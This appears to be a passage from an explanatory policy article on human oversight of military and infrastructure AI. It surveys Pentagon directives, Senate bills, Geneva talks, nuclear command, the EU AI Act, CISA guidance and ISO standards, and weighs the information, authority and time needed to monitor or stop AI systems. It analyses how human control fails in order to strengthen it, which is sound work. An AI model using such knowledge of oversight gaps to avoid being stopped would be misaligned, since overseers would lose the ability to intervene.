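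Other recent policies put more emphasis on speed. The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. Moving quickly is sensible when enemy drones are already attacking a base, but reviewers will have less time to find a fault before troops rely on the equipment. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire.

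### Bills in Congress

A directive is easier to change than a law because the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists several new requirements in the bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and it would have to supply adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The department would have to record failures and near misses.

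These provisions are clearer about information and authority than the directive. The summary mentions no minimum time for intervention, though supervision would be of little use without one. Enforcement may also be difficult, because the bill gives more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the draft is meant to regulate them without slowing their adoption.

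The text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced rival proposals in the Senate. Congress still appeared to be working on the wider defense bill in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon planned to seek new legal powers that month. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January 2027. This improves the prospects of his approach even if this bill fails.

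### The Geneva talks

Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to watch closely enough to notice. If a weapon loses contact with its operators, nobody may be able to cancel the attack.

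Countries have spent more than a decade discussing specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Before that agreement, US and Russian diplomats removed several provisions during about 15 hours of closed talks, according to Fakti.bg, which cited a Washington Post report based on three unnamed sources. The deleted provisions included requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that attackers take ethical considerations into account, and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

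That check would have put a person in the loop for at least some attacks. The wording on predictability matters most when nobody can intervene, because commanders then have to be confident beforehand about what the weapon will do. Norbert Wiener made a similar argument in 1960. The deletions are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own directive, which requires reliability tests and weapons that "function as anticipated." US diplomats may have objected more to an international obligation than to the standard itself.

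The treaty's review conference met in Geneva that November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), writing from the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate." The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

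The expert group will recommend whether that instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others. In October, 163 states had backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations.

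The ICRC's approach would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can foresee and limit the others, but it would not require a human to supervise every weapon. A narrower agreement that includes the main military powers might prevent more harm than a strict treaty they refuse to join, but so far they have accepted neither.

Another obstacle is that "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India notes. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the US definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

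### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to requiring a human decision for the functions that could do the most harm. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China had never said this jointly before, but their statement did not set up inspections or define "control".

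It also covered only the final decision. A leader with full authority to refuse a launch may still act on a false warning like the one Stanislav Petrov received in 1983. Broader US nuclear policy in 2022 committed the country to keeping a person in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. A framework issued with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI, NSM-25, prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove that person.

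The June 2026 order rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance," presumably including that prohibition. The order's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex. The Senate committee's draft would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which comes before the decision to launch.

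dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports a warning from Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, that AI is reducing the role of human judgment in military affairs, including nuclear ones. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for it and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. A warning could help leaders recognize a malfunction if it arrives before anyone has to respond to the malfunction.

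### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed civilian requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, so a button that switched off the water tank's AI controller but left the inlet valve open would not be enough.

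The developer must build in the necessary measures or specify them for the company that uses the system. That company must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 therefore covers two parts of the test, information and authority, in some detail, but it covers time only implicitly. The Act requires "effective" oversight suited to the system's risks and autonomy, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that oversight isn't effective if the tank overflows before anyone can reach the button. However, the Act sets no response time and doesn't require a timed demonstration.

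It also does not forbid full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen note that suitable measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. These limits suit fast tasks such as balancing a power grid.

In critical infrastructure, the high-risk rules apply to AI used as a safety component in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's general definition of a safety component covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an AI that controls a valve. But an explanatory passage describes safety components more narrowly, as those that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed to run it, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A utility could therefore argue that the rules don't cover its ordinary AI controller, even though a fault in that controller might start an accident.

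The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. Neither the tank's original control rule nor the software that caused the Therac-25 overdoses would count as AI. Other safety laws apply to such equipment, but the oversight duty in Article 14 depends on the kind of software as well as the danger.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the National Law Review reported that month. Under the Act's transitional rules, many systems in use before the duties begin will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A utility that installs an AI controller in 2027 may therefore run it for years without meeting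 Article 14.

### Guidance for industrial operators

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, published more specific guidance for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises companies to consider whether they need AI at all before connecting it to industrial equipment, and to keep people responsible for safety decisions. The agencies add that large language models in particular are almost certainly unsuitable for making those decisions.

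The guidance recommends keeping a person in the loop for important actions. If the AI fails, operators should be able to bypass it and return to conventional or manual control without disrupting essential services. Companies should include this switch in their safety procedures and practice it, because operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to take over. The guidance also favors sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection into that network.

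Like OpenAI's limits on internet access, that last recommendation works even if nobody notices a problem, but it also prevents the AI from doing any work that requires direct control. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that wants the AI to do that work can ignore it.

### AI in safety functions

International standards bodies have begun to treat the same problem as one of engineering. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI by how they could affect a safety function. Applied to the water tank and its automatic trip, the main categories are roughly these:

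| Usage level | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within the safety system | AI decides when the trip closes the valve |
| A2 | Assists the safety system without making its decisions | AI warns that the trip's switch is wearing out |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | AI helps write the trip's software |
| C | Works outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly | AI controls the water level from day to day |
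| D | Cannot affect the safety system | AI on a separate network drafts customers' bills |

Level C shows why the controller's quality still matters when there is a conventional trip. Suppose the trip fails one in every hundred times it is needed. If it has to act once every ten years under the old controller, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If it has to act once a year under an AI controller, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

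The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards, such as IEC 61508. The second needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A small, fixed network with a few measured inputs might belong in the second class, but a language model that writes its own plans is much harder to place there. One way to use AI that engineers can't fully verify is to surround it with safety functions that contain no AI, as Simplex does with its simple backup controller.

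ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, concerns whether people or other systems can take control of an automated AI system. It covers observing the system's state, transferring control, handling uncertainty during the transfer, and verifying that these functions work. It also accounts for the time and other resources a transfer takes, while most laws are vague about the time condition.

For example, suppose the level in the tank is rising 1 cm per second and the rim is at 5 m. An operator who needs 70 seconds to understand the problem and close the valve must take over by 4.3 m, while an automatic backup that needs 11 seconds could wait until 4.89 m. Transfers at 4.3 m and 4.9 m would both satisfy a rule that only required the system to "return control to a human," although the second would be too late for the operator to prevent an overflow.

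Neither document is law. TR 5469 is a report without binding requirements, and companies can choose whether to follow TS 8200. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from the two documents that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time.

### A human in name only

The rules compare as follows on information, authority and time:

| Rule | Status | Information | Authority | Time |
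|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | Feedback on system status | Procedures to deactivate | Only for operator-supervised weapons |
| Senate draft | Not law | Monitoring data | Intervention and manual control | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for infrastructure | Limits and anomalies | Override and safe stop | Implied by effective oversight |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Understanding the AI's role and limits | Human decisions and bypass | No general limit |
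| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | Observable state | Transfer of control | Part of the transfer |

Critics argue that even under a rule with all three conditions, a supervisor may be unable to do the job. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for. He argued that such policies can make things worse by giving officials a reason to adopt faulty systems. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

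In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a related danger, in which human operators absorb the blame for failures they had little control over. She likened them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shoot-down may be an example.

A requirement for human approval can also fail when there are too many decisions to check properly. Fakti.bg, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took 20 minutes, about 14 people would have to work around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day. An army that assigned only two people could still report that a person had approved every strike, even though they wouldn't have had time to check most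 of them properly.

Supporters of oversight duties can reply that this arithmetic shows why the duties matter, since a real duty to check targets would force the army to assign more people or slow the attacks. A developer who must provide a safe stop has to design one before selling the system, just as nuclear plants had to improve their valve indicators after Three Mile Island. Duties also specify who must act. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that automation can blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners, and the AI Act addresses this by giving separate duties to the developer and the user.

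This reply is persuasive only if someone enforces the duty. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department's guidelines encourage such monitoring but lack the force of a directive, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions.

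Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Directive 3000.09 already partly does this by requiring reviewers to verify, before fielding, that tests have shown operators can exercise judgment. These tests would be more convincing if they included timed drills, as nuclear plants use, in which targets arrived at the speed of a real attack and some were deliberately wrong.
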